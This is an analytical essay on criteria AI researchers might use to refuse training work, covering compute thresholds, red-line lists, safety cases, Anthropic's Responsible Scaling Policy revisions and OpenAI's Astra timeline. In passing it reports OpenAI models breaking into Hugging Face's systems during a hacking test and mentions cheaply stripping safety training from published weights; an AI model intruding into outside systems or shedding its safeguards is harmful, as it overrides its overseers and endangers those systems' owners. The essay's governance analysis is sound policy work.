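The principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project, makes the first prediction. Under the 2024 guidance, this person did not have to consult anyone but had to consider what other experts would likely expect. The new policy requires a written attestation. A committee of at least five experts at the institution examines any project that might qualify, and then the funding agency and the independent body review it. The independent body may audit up to a quarter of the attestations of no danger. A scientist who deliberately files a false attestation can lose federal funding for up to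 five years. If an experiment produces a dangerous result that nobody predicted, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

Critics have faulted the use of these predictions as both too lenient and too strict. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported complaints that the HHS panel reviewed only a handful of experiments after 2017, allowed almost all of them, and never reviewed coronavirus work in Wuhan. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reported experts' fears that the new policy would stop research that helps countries prepare for outbreaks. The rules have also been unstable. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety practitioners interpreted the 2024 policy, noted that the government rescinded it soon after introducing it.

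An AI researcher could borrow the 2024 wording and refuse to work on a run if qualified people would expect, with non-trivial likelihood, that the model will cross a named threshold. Someone who put the chance at 15 per cent would probably refuse, even though they'd expect the model to stay below the threshold. Researchers using this rule wouldn't have to wait for a test, but they would have to rely on forecasts. A biologist can usually base a forecast on a specific hypothesis and similar experiments, whereas developers hope that a large pretraining run will improve a model at almost everything. Researchers who distrust such forecasts need a criterion that doesn't depend on them.

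### Limits on training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 uses 10^26, the same figure as a 2023 US executive order. Developers who exceed these thresholds have extra duties but may still train the model. A researcher could turn either number into a stricter personal rule, such as "I will not work on a run that we expect to exceed 10^26 operations."

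Engineers can estimate the number of operations before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly four times the European threshold and less than half the Californian one.

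An engineer who used the European threshold would have refused to work on Llama 3.1. That would have been a false alarm, at least by Meta's account, since its studies found that the model gave would-be attackers no significant advantage.

The rule can also miss dangerous models. Russell testified that researchers had easily repurposed an AI system for drug discovery. In under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, including some that it predicted would be more toxic than known chemical weapons. Specialised systems like this need far less computing power than a large language model, so neither limit would have given its developers a reason to refuse. A compute limit also wouldn't stop someone from spending $200 to remove the safety training from published weights.

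A fixed compute limit also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after, barely above the European limit. The researcher could divide their own limit by three every year to keep up, but it would soon cover runs at universities and small companies.

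Toh and Jain accept that compute is a coarse measure, and they recommend using it as "a floor, not a ceiling". They would let a large training run place a model in a stricter tier, but wouldn't treat a small run as proof that a model is harmless. Defenders can add that a compute limit errs in predictable ways. A researcher knows beforehand that it will cover some harmless models, and a model can't change whether the limit applies by gaming tests.

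### Lists of forbidden work

Some researchers might prefer to refuse particular tasks whatever the model's size. The best-known lists of AI prohibitions are written for governments. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the United Nations in September 2025, gives examples such as handing nuclear launch decisions to AI or deploying systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction. Most of its examples concern use or deployment, which come too late for someone who wants to refuse before training, but two also cover development. One would prohibit systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, and the other, systems that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of them.

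A researcher who plans to refuse needs a list of the everyday tasks they will not do, such as "I will not write tasks or graders that reward a model for breaking into computers." That rule would exclude some useful defensive work. A model that finds a flaw for a software maintainer often has to break into a test copy of the program to prove the flaw is real, so training it for defence can involve the same exercise as training it for attack.

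The list would also miss a model that learned to hack from ordinary programming, so a team could follow every item and still build a model skilled at cyberattacks. Russell told Bello in 2024 that language models were already very good at writing code that combines existing programs, and that it would be no surprise if they combined existing attacks in new ways.

Writing the list precisely is difficult too. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends first defining what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly unacceptable, then using specific cases to narrow the grey area between them. In cybersecurity, explaining a published flaw might be clearly acceptable, while rewarding unsupervised attacks on realistic copies of a power grid might be clearly unacceptable. Writing an attack on a known flaw inside a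 sealed test system would fall in between. According to the article, self-replication is easier to define than "power-seeking", since a model might gather extra computing power for a harmless purpose that its user chose.

US biosecurity officials have also had trouble with lists. Part of the 2024 policy relied on a checklist of agents and toxins, and the government described the 2026 version as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach. Lists also tend to be written after incidents occur. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) argues that monitoring incidents can supply the evidence needed to identify and refine red lines, but that evidence would come too late for a researcher who wants to act before the first incident.

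Supporters of lists can reply that a list doesn't have to prevent a capability to be useful. If nobody writes hacking tasks, models may still learn to hack, but probably more slowly and less well, which gives cybersecurity defenders time. Lists may also be easier to agree on than other rules. According to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, Anthropic refused in early 2026 to remove restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then signed a letter urging their companies to keep the same limits. But the letter was about what customers may do with a model, and it is less clear that employees would agree on which training tasks to refuse.

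### Safeguards before training

The third kind of line comes closest to Russell's view. A researcher refuses to work on a run until the company has shown that it can keep the resulting model safe. Unlike an if-then commitment, this rule applies even when there is no sign of a dangerous capability. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (2025) recommends that developers of the most powerful systems make a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, at the design stage. *Affirmative safety* (2024) suggests a narrower requirement. If researchers discovered a way to build AI with mathematical guarantees of safety, governments might require developers to use it, but only for models past a certain capability threshold.

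*Safety Cases* (2024) sorts the arguments that a developer could make into four groups:

- Inability: the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe.
- Control: the model might be capable of it, but outside measures would prevent it.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause a catastrophe but will behave well.
- Deference: the developer relies on the judgement of a credible AI adviser.

Before training, there is no model to examine, so a developer has little evidence that it will be trustworthy and can only forecast that it will be unable to cause serious harm. The easiest argument to prepare early is control, meaning that safeguards will contain the model, because engineers can build an isolated test environment and attack it before they put a model in it. A rule requiring such tests might have kept OpenAI's unreleased model away from Hugging Face.

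A strict version of the rule, which required proof that a model would stay within red lines, would stop almost all work on AI models. The OECD article says that developers of many systems based on language models "probably" cannot provide such proof. A researcher who insisted on it would have to refuse to help train a model that summarises hospital notes, or one that safety researchers needed to test a new monitoring method.

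A lenient rule would let through a dangerous model if its developer had written a persuasive but mistaken safety case. Russell told Bello that Boeing persuaded the US government to relax its rules for new aircraft and introduced the 737 Max without the usual long certification. Two crashes then killed 346 people. A safety case that a company writes and approves itself could fail in the same way.

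The OECD article answers the complaint about strictness by comparing AI with nuclear power. A plant operator must show that the chance of failure is extremely low, even if nobody yet knows how to design a plant that meets the standard. The article argues that the required level of safety should depend on what people need for protection, whether or not developers can currently achieve it. This is a strong argument for a regulator, who can impose the same standard on every company. It gives less support to a single researcher, whose refusal leaves competitors free to continue.

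### Comparing the three lines

The table compares the three lines on the five requirements for a refusal criterion.

| Requirement | Compute limit | List of forbidden work | Safeguards first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable before contributing | Yes, from the plan for the run | Yes, when a manager assigns the task | Yes, if the company makes its case before training |
| Researcher can tell whether it applies | Usually, unless the company restricts the figures | Usually, but managers can split a project into tasks that look harmless | Only with access to the evidence and the skill to judge it |
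| Specific | Very | Varies: good for self-replication, poor for power-seeking | Poor, unless the rule names the safeguards |
| Hard for the employer to change | Yes, though legislators can revise the legal figures | Yes, if the researchers keep their own list | No, if the employer decides what counts as adequate |
| Shared by colleagues | Everyone can cite the same laws, but the laws permit larger runs | Good for some uses, uncertain for training tasks | Many may accept the principle and disagree about the proof |

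A researcher can apply all three before contributing, but none of them measures the danger itself. A compute limit is the easiest to apply but the least closely connected to harm, while a demand for safeguards addresses the harm directly but is the most open to dispute.

A researcher could combine them, much as the US biology policy bans some experiments and sends others for review. For example, the researcher could refuse to write offensive tasks for a model of any size, and refuse to join any run above 10^25 operations until outside experts have tried and failed to break the company's isolation and security measures. Small runs could then go ahead without a full safety case, while large ones would have to meet a standard more specific than "safe". The combination would still miss the drug-discovery system unless the list also mentioned toxic molecules. It could also delay large runs, since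 the US policy allows its biology reviewers 90 days for each project. Engineers could limit the delay by asking for the review when managers first propose a run.

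## The case for safeguards and joint slowing over individual refusal

When researchers refuse work, whether at a published threshold or before training begins, other companies can still carry on. Some people who share their fears conclude that when a model has a dangerous capability, its developer should add protections, or all developers should slow down together. On this view, a careful researcher does more good by staying to build the safeguards and pressing for a joint slowdown.

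Anthropic moved towards this position on 24 February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause alone. It revised both its thresholds and what it required when a model crossed them, so researchers who borrow a refusal criterion from an employer have reason to study the change.

### The collective-action argument

Anthropic reasoned in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

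One company's pause increases the overall risk of catastrophe only if it makes its rivals more dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that company A's next model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the models of its rivals B and C have a 3 per cent chance each. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 6.9 per cent (1 − 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.97). If A stops and nothing else changes, the chance falls to about 5.9 per cent. But B and C might win A's customers and spend the money on larger models. If their risk rose to 4 per cent each, the total would be about 7.8 per cent, higher than before A stopped. Anthropic gave no estimate of how strongly its rivals would respond.

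The argument is weaker against a single researcher's refusal. An engineer who refuses to work on one training run barely changes A's position, so the refusal may achieve little, but it also gives B and C almost no advantage. The loss is larger if the engineer leaves the company and would otherwise have worked on its safeguards.

People who accept the argument still disagree about whether companies could slow down together. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers stop jointly when tests find dangerous capabilities. It draws on a survey of 51 experts and reports that 93 per cent of them thought AI labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey statement did not cover what a lab should do if its rivals carried on.

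Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a game in which all players would be better off if everyone held back, but each gains by pressing ahead. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, rejects the comparison in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If he is right, those companies have little reason to join a voluntary slowdown, and governments would probably have to impose one.

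### What Anthropic promised before 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from customers or delete the weights, depending on which safeguards were missing.

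Anthropic also promised to monitor new models during pretraining. If a model reached the effective compute of the one that needed ASL-3 security, the company would pause training until that security was in place. It could then resume even if the protections against misuse by customers were unfinished.

In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR warned that voluntary commitments would probably not contain the risks. It also suggested an exception under which a company might keep going if its rivals' conduct was dangerous enough and it had exhausted other ways to stop them, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

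Anthropic's first exception was narrower, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. It covered an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in a way that put the world at serious risk. The rationale was that Anthropic's contribution to the total risk would be small. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in making the case for US regulation. Williams and Freund conclude that every commitment in the old policy was conditional in principle.

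The full history shows how often the text has changed:

| Version | Date | Changes that matter most to a refuser |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Introduced AI Safety Levels and the promise to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Redefined ASLs as sets of safeguards, added an AI research threshold and widened the exception for rivals' conduct |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes, split the research threshold in two and dropped a promise to define tests for the next level in advance |
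| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause and separated company plans from industry recommendations |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Reworded the research threshold and made explicit that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports |
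| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised the research threshold again and limited who must receive fully unredacted Risk Reports |

Version 2.2, which appeared in the same month that Anthropic activated ASL-3, slightly eased a safeguard but left the threshold unchanged. The company explained that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people misusing the model, and that the few employees able to steal it added little to that danger. A researcher who watched only the thresholds when deciding whether to refuse work would have missed the change.

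### What version 3.0 changed

The table sets the requirements of version 2.2 beside the company plans and industry recommendations that replaced them.

| Capability | Required by version 2.2 | Anthropic's own plan in version 3.0 | Recommendation for the industry in version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons help for people with basic training | ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
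| Weapons help for expert teams | ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic had yet to define | ASL-3-strength protections for more uses, and advice to policymakers | A similar argument that covers well-funded attackers |
| Automating an entry-level AI researcher | ASL-3 security, and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks of models pursuing the wrong goals | No longer a threshold | No longer a threshold |
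| Dramatically faster AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a similar written case | Security research, central logs of AI development, tests of the models' behaviour and Risk Reports | A strong argument that covers attackers backed by top states, the company's own insiders and the models themselves |

For the two most dangerous capabilities, Anthropic's recommendation would probably mean Level 4 on a security scale from the research organisation RAND, a level that should stop state-level attackers from stealing a model's weights. Under its old policy, Anthropic expected to reach comparable security before training such models, but it now makes no unconditional promise to do so. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

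Anthropic also dropped its lists of controls for higher ASLs. It had never defined those levels in detail, and it decided that a fixed list was too rigid for models that did not yet exist. It now describes what a developer's safety argument has to establish.

Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, depending on its competitors. If it has, or will soon have, a model that meets its research threshold, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk. This promise ends if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead. If instead every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good. It also promises to make a significant effort to copy any competitor's safeguard that is better and costs no more, but not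 necessarily to delay while doing so.

Neither promise to delay covers the case that troubles many would-be refusers, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic adds in its current text that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances. An employee can cite that sentence to managers, but it doesn't oblige the company to stop. Karnofsky expected the promises about competitors to have little effect either way, partly because a company can seldom know how well its rivals protect their models.

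### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, US politics had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the highest safety requirements alone. It illustrated the last problem with RAND's judgement that Level 5 security, which would stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, is "currently not possible".

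In 2023, Karnofsky imagined a single threshold that companies would reach early enough to avoid causing serious risk, but late enough that their evidence would persuade governments to act. Instead, the evidence was still ambiguous more than nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3. He argues that a company that paused during such a period would seem to be raising a false alarm and would encourage its competitors. He also thinks a company in the lead can propose a truce more credibly than one that has dropped out.

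Williams and Freund see more value in a pause, which they think would have been a credible sign of danger and might have pushed others to act. Karnofsky can imagine circumstances that would justify one, but has little confidence that anyone could define them well in advance. He also predicted that no leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. OpenAI's two-week halt to some reinforcement learning in August 2026 was at most a small exception.

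Karnofsky's most troubling evidence is that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous capabilities, although he does not believe Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that a model would cross the higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to have the required protections ready by then without pausing, potentially for years. Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have badly damaged the company. If a large group of employees promised to stop work on the day of such a declaration, that would add to the pressure.

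The same account gives evidence that a threshold can do good when it leads to protections. To meet the ASL-3 requirement, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. Several teams had to work together to make them fast and cheap, handle customer complaints and install them on partners' platforms. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the policy, though he isn't sure the result justified all the effort. He considers the results of the security work more mixed, because the focus on preventing theft of the weights may have drawn attention away from ordinary weaknesses elsewhere.

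Refusing to work on the model would not have produced those classifiers. But a researcher could refuse to train the next model and still help build them, so refusal conflicts with building safeguards only when the researcher resigns or the employer will not allow the change of job.

### When the employer moves the line

Some critics had relied on Anthropic's earlier promise. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* at LessWrong recalled that Anthropic employees, in almost every conversation about the policy, had described it as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

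Others had never believed that Anthropic would pause. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a post from before the policy's rewrite, argued that the policy did not strictly require a pause and Anthropic would be unlikely to pause in practice. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky reminded readers that he had called the policy empty, and someone else in the discussion asked for a source showing the prediction in context.

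Williams and Freund also disliked the rewrite at first. They worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without publishing anything like Anthropic's Risk Reports. They also thought that a company that believes only collective action can work should campaign harder for regulation. But they came to think that openly dropping the promise was better than keeping it and falling behind, or keeping it on paper and using the exception. Using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to understate its contribution to the risk.

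This defence is persuasive for a company that did not expect to keep its word, but it does not release an employee who separately promised to refuse work. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold. The timing alone does not show that Anthropic was trying to avoid the threshold, since Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for a year. But anyone who had planned to refuse once a model crossed the threshold would never hear from Anthropic that one had.

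OpenAI's clause on rival releases also lets it adjust its safeguards. The company must first confirm that the rival has released a system the clause covers, and it must acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Anthropic's old exception could apply sooner, when a rival was on track to cross a threshold, and unlike OpenAI's clause, it did not require Anthropic to remain more careful than the rival.

An engineer might promise not to work on a Critical model until OpenAI's required safeguards exist. A competitor's careless release could then make that condition easier to meet without making OpenAI's model any safer.

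The refuser's best reply is to rely on the older policy, version 2.2. An Anthropic employee could still refuse to help train a model that dramatically speeds up AI progress until the company can protect the weights from state-level thieves. But version 2.2 has the same exception for rivals' conduct, so the employee has to decide whether to adopt that exception. Version 2.2 also leaves ASL-4 undefined. The new policy helps here because its industry recommendations describe in more detail what Anthropic thinks safety would take. Anthropic must also discuss in its Risk Reports whether it believes it meets those recommendations.

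Karnofsky objects to binding promises mainly because people make them before they understand the problem, and the objection applies to individuals as much as to companies. For example, someone who had held to Anthropic's original threshold for autonomous replication would have kept refusing work after the company decided the threshold was too low.

A refuser could therefore change a personal rule when a revision rests on new evidence about how dangerous a capability is, but not when it rests on a competitor's behaviour. The February 2026 rewrite rested on both, so the refuser would have to separate the two reasons.

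### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, after OpenAI's models intruded into Hugging Face's systems, employees of several leading companies published a statement supporting preparations for a joint slowdown. The signatories warned that AI research might soon become automated and that the resulting progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

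The statement asked only for the means to slow down later, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) notes that it did not ask any company to slow down at the time. It also did not name a capability that should trigger a slowdown, so a joint effort would still need to decide on one, as individual refusers must. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the language was far too mild. He argued that a bridge would be closed immediately if experts disagreed as sharply about whether it would collapse.

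A first-day copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By early August the total was 1,324, according to Willison, who blogs about software and AI. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces an estimate that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google and its DeepMind division. The estimate used LinkedIn's employee counts, and the signatories include recruiters and sales staff as well as researchers. Almost nobody from xAI seems to have signed, which fits Karnofsky's doubt that every company wants to slow down.

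These numbers are weak evidence of how many people would refuse work. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it, so their employees could add their names without opposing management. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, stayed anonymous. Their reasons may have varied, but an organiser who needs people to stop work openly should not count on all 267.

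The signatories differ on how much to slow AI development. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no one was willing to stop alone, so survival required a coordinated slowdown. Micah Carroll, a colleague, thought the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Vie McCoy, another OpenAI employee, supported slower progress but opposed stopping. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. The signatories do seem to want the option of slowing down together. Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, pointed out that even this could raise problems under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

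By September, some people wanted the companies to act without waiting for Washington. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all the leading labs to agree on a pacing framework immediately. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had signed the July statement, believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

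## How late the measurement comes

A researcher who plans to refuse work at a capability threshold needs the test result while there is still work to refuse. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 are good evidence on timing because both companies described what they found and what they did next. Both companies acted on a "cannot rule out" finding, meaning they applied a threshold's safeguards because their tests no longer showed that the model was below it.

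### Astra from February to September 2026

OpenAI had a warning about cyberattacks well before it tested Astra. In February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity, and it later rated GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, as High too. An engineer could have taken those ratings as a sign that Critical might come next and declined to write hacking tasks for Astra's reinforcement learning, but a rule that named only the Critical level would have given them no reason to do so.

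In July, other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking skill. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It also paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused any part of development over safety. The pause affected reinforcement learning, so Astra's pretraining engineers had almost certainly finished their part.

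On the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests and assessments from experts, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It announced this the next day. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. The tests took only days, so OpenAI might have reached this conclusion sooner by running them earlier, unless Astra became this capable only late in its training.

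On 18 August, product work and smaller training runs were going ahead, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company restarted it on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. On 1 September, after expert tests against a well-defended browser and operating system, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

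The restart therefore came four days before the confirmation. OpenAI said the larger runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra, so this was the kind of "next run" that a threshold refuser would want to decline. A researcher who had promised to stop when OpenAI confirmed a Critical model could have joined the run on 28 August and would have had to leave it on 1 September, while one who had promised to stop at a "cannot rule out" finding would have had three weeks' notice.

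The date of the confirmation was easy to get wrong. On 18 August, Forlini wrote that Astra had met the Critical threshold, but in its own post that day OpenAI said only that Astra might.

| Date in 2026 | What a researcher could know | What they could still refuse | What was already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI treats a model as High in cybersecurity | Hacking tasks and graders for later models | Training of the High model |
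| July, after the intrusion | OpenAI's models can break into a real company, but there is no finding about Astra | Returning to reinforcement learning after the pause | Astra's pretraining and some of its reinforcement learning |
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical | Further training of Astra, the largest run and preparations for release | Training of the version that OpenAI tested |
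| 18 August | The largest run is on hold while smaller ones continue | The largest run, and smaller runs that prepare for it | Part of the security work needed to resume |
| 28 August | Staff on the largest run know that it has restarted | Continuing that run | Preparation for the run |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical, and OpenAI considers its safeguards sufficient for release | The last release work and the training of successors | Most of the release work, and four days of the restarted run |
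| 3 September | Customers can use Astra | Weakening its safeguards or training its successors | The release |

### Which event stopped the work

OpenAI attributed the two-week pause to the July intrusion, in which Astra played no part. It used the time to isolate its training systems and expand its monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise reports that the company introduced strict controls on training and testing after the intrusion, then strengthened them when it found that Astra might be Critical.

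The threshold finding led OpenAI to add conditions for Astra itself. OpenAI was already introducing monitoring for reinforcement learning and tests in which its most capable models used tools. After 7 August, it required monitoring of all of Astra's tool use. It also encrypted Astra's checkpoints and restricted access to them. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it added an alignment evaluation, which checked whether the model behaved as intended and could block internal use.

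The cause of the longer delay to the largest run is less clear. In August, OpenAI gave both the intrusion and the finding about Astra as reasons for slowing down, and it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In September, it said the delay gave it time to set higher standards for the safety and security of the training environment. The intrusion and the finding probably both contributed.

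Astra is therefore weaker evidence for thresholds than it first appears from the dates. The clearest halt in training followed an accident, and the threshold finding mostly changed the conditions under which work on Astra could continue. A researcher could add incidents to their refusal criterion, for example by promising to stop reinforcement learning on models that use tools if one of the company's models breaks into an outside system. That rule would have applied in July, before OpenAI had any finding about Astra, but it takes effect only after a model has harmed someone.

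### Claude Opus 4 and the "cannot rule out" finding

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, it judged that the model did not need ASL-3 safeguards but that models in the near future might. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had improved in every area that Anthropic tested for catastrophic risk, and in trials it had given people some help with proxy tasks for weapons work. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) recounts that Anthropic decided to start putting the safeguards in place before any model required them.

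Anthropic gathered more evidence while Claude Opus 4 was still in training. It tested several snapshots from different points in the process, including helpful-only versions, and considered the trend across them as well as the scores of the final release candidates. Claude Opus 4 did better than its predecessor on tasks about acquiring viruses, and several outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tested. Anthropic could rule out the need for ASL-4 safeguards, but not the need for ASL-3 safeguards.

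In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. *Activating ASL3 protections* adds that the company might remove or adjust them if it later found the model was below the threshold. Anthropic announced its finding when it released the model, whereas OpenAI announced its finding about Astra 27 days before release. A researcher who waited for Anthropic's announcement could not have refused any of the work that went into Claude Opus 4.

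A researcher who stopped work on new models at the earlier warning, after Claude Sonnet 3.7, would have avoided this problem, but would have refused work on Claude Sonnet 4 as well as Claude Opus 4. Anthropic released the two models together, with Claude Sonnet 4 under the weaker ASL-2 safeguards, so by its judgement refusing to work on that model would have been a false alarm. The warning gave people more time to act, but they could not tell from it which of the next models would be dangerous.

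Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had set a formal rule for "cannot rule out" findings. If Anthropic could not show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, even if outsiders improved it with widely available techniques, it had to treat the model as having crossed that threshold. The company expected that it might be unable to rule out the risk for a substantial period, even while its models were not demonstrably close to a threshold.

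Under this rule, the finding comes earlier, because a company loses confidence that a model is safe before it has proof that the model is dangerous. But the finding may also cover many harmless models. Anthropic has kept using similar precautions. It reports on its Transparency Hub that it gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5, "treating it as having" a capability level called CB-1. If companies classify most new models this way, a researcher who refuses at every precautionary finding will refuse work on most of them.

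### How often Anthropic must test

Version 2.2 kept the two triggers for testing from October 2024, a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of later improvements. A pretrained model met the first condition if it did as well on relevant tasks, such as coding and science, as the last fully assessed model would have done with four times the training compute. Anthropic counted the later improvements in months because it could not measure how much capability they added. It aimed to finish the tests and reach a decision within about a month.

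Gains from reinforcement learning, the stage that OpenAI paused for Astra, would have fallen mainly under the six-month trigger. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late, and that the extra time had let its staff bring out more of the model's abilities. It then extended the interval from three months to six to avoid rushed tests. A hurried test can miss a dangerous ability, but the change doubled how long a researcher might wait for a result.

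In the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critic doubted that the policy guaranteed an assessment even once every six months, because Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed. Someone replied that the policy plainly required a comprehensive assessment at least that often. That may be what Anthropic intended, but the critic was right about the wording, because a late routine check would also delay the full assessment.

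Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced both triggers with publication deadlines. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and it must publish an analysis of an unusually risky model in internal use within 30 days of determining that the model poses the extra risk. That determination may come well after the model acquired the ability. Neither deadline applies to a model that is still in training and that staff have not begun to use.

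Williams and Freund welcomed the attention to internal models, since a model can be dangerous before its release. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the rule covered risks from all of the company's thresholds, including those for biological weapons, but version 3.4 (2026) limits it to automated research and to misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. This makes some sense, because a terrorist cannot use a model that only staff can reach unless someone steals it. Still, a researcher who worries about biological weapons can no longer count on an analysis before the model's release.

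### How much a model can gain between tests

Suppose the danger begins at 100 units of effective compute, and a company's best model is at 40 units when the company tests it on 1 January. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective scale grows ninefold, so it triples every six months (√9 = 3). At that pace, the company's models pass 100 units around 1 June. Under version 2.2, the next assessment is due on 1 July, when the models have reached 120 units, and it takes a month. When the company gets the result, its models are at about 144 units, and its researchers have been working beyond the danger point for two months.

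The table compares this with progress at double the normal pace, or 81-fold growth in a year. The last column shows what happens if the company tests only every six months and has no fourfold trigger.

| | Normal pace | Double pace | Double pace, six-month trigger only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models pass 100 units | About 1 June | Mid-March | Mid-March |
| Assessment begins | 1 July, at 120 units | Late April, at 160 units | 1 July, at 360 units |
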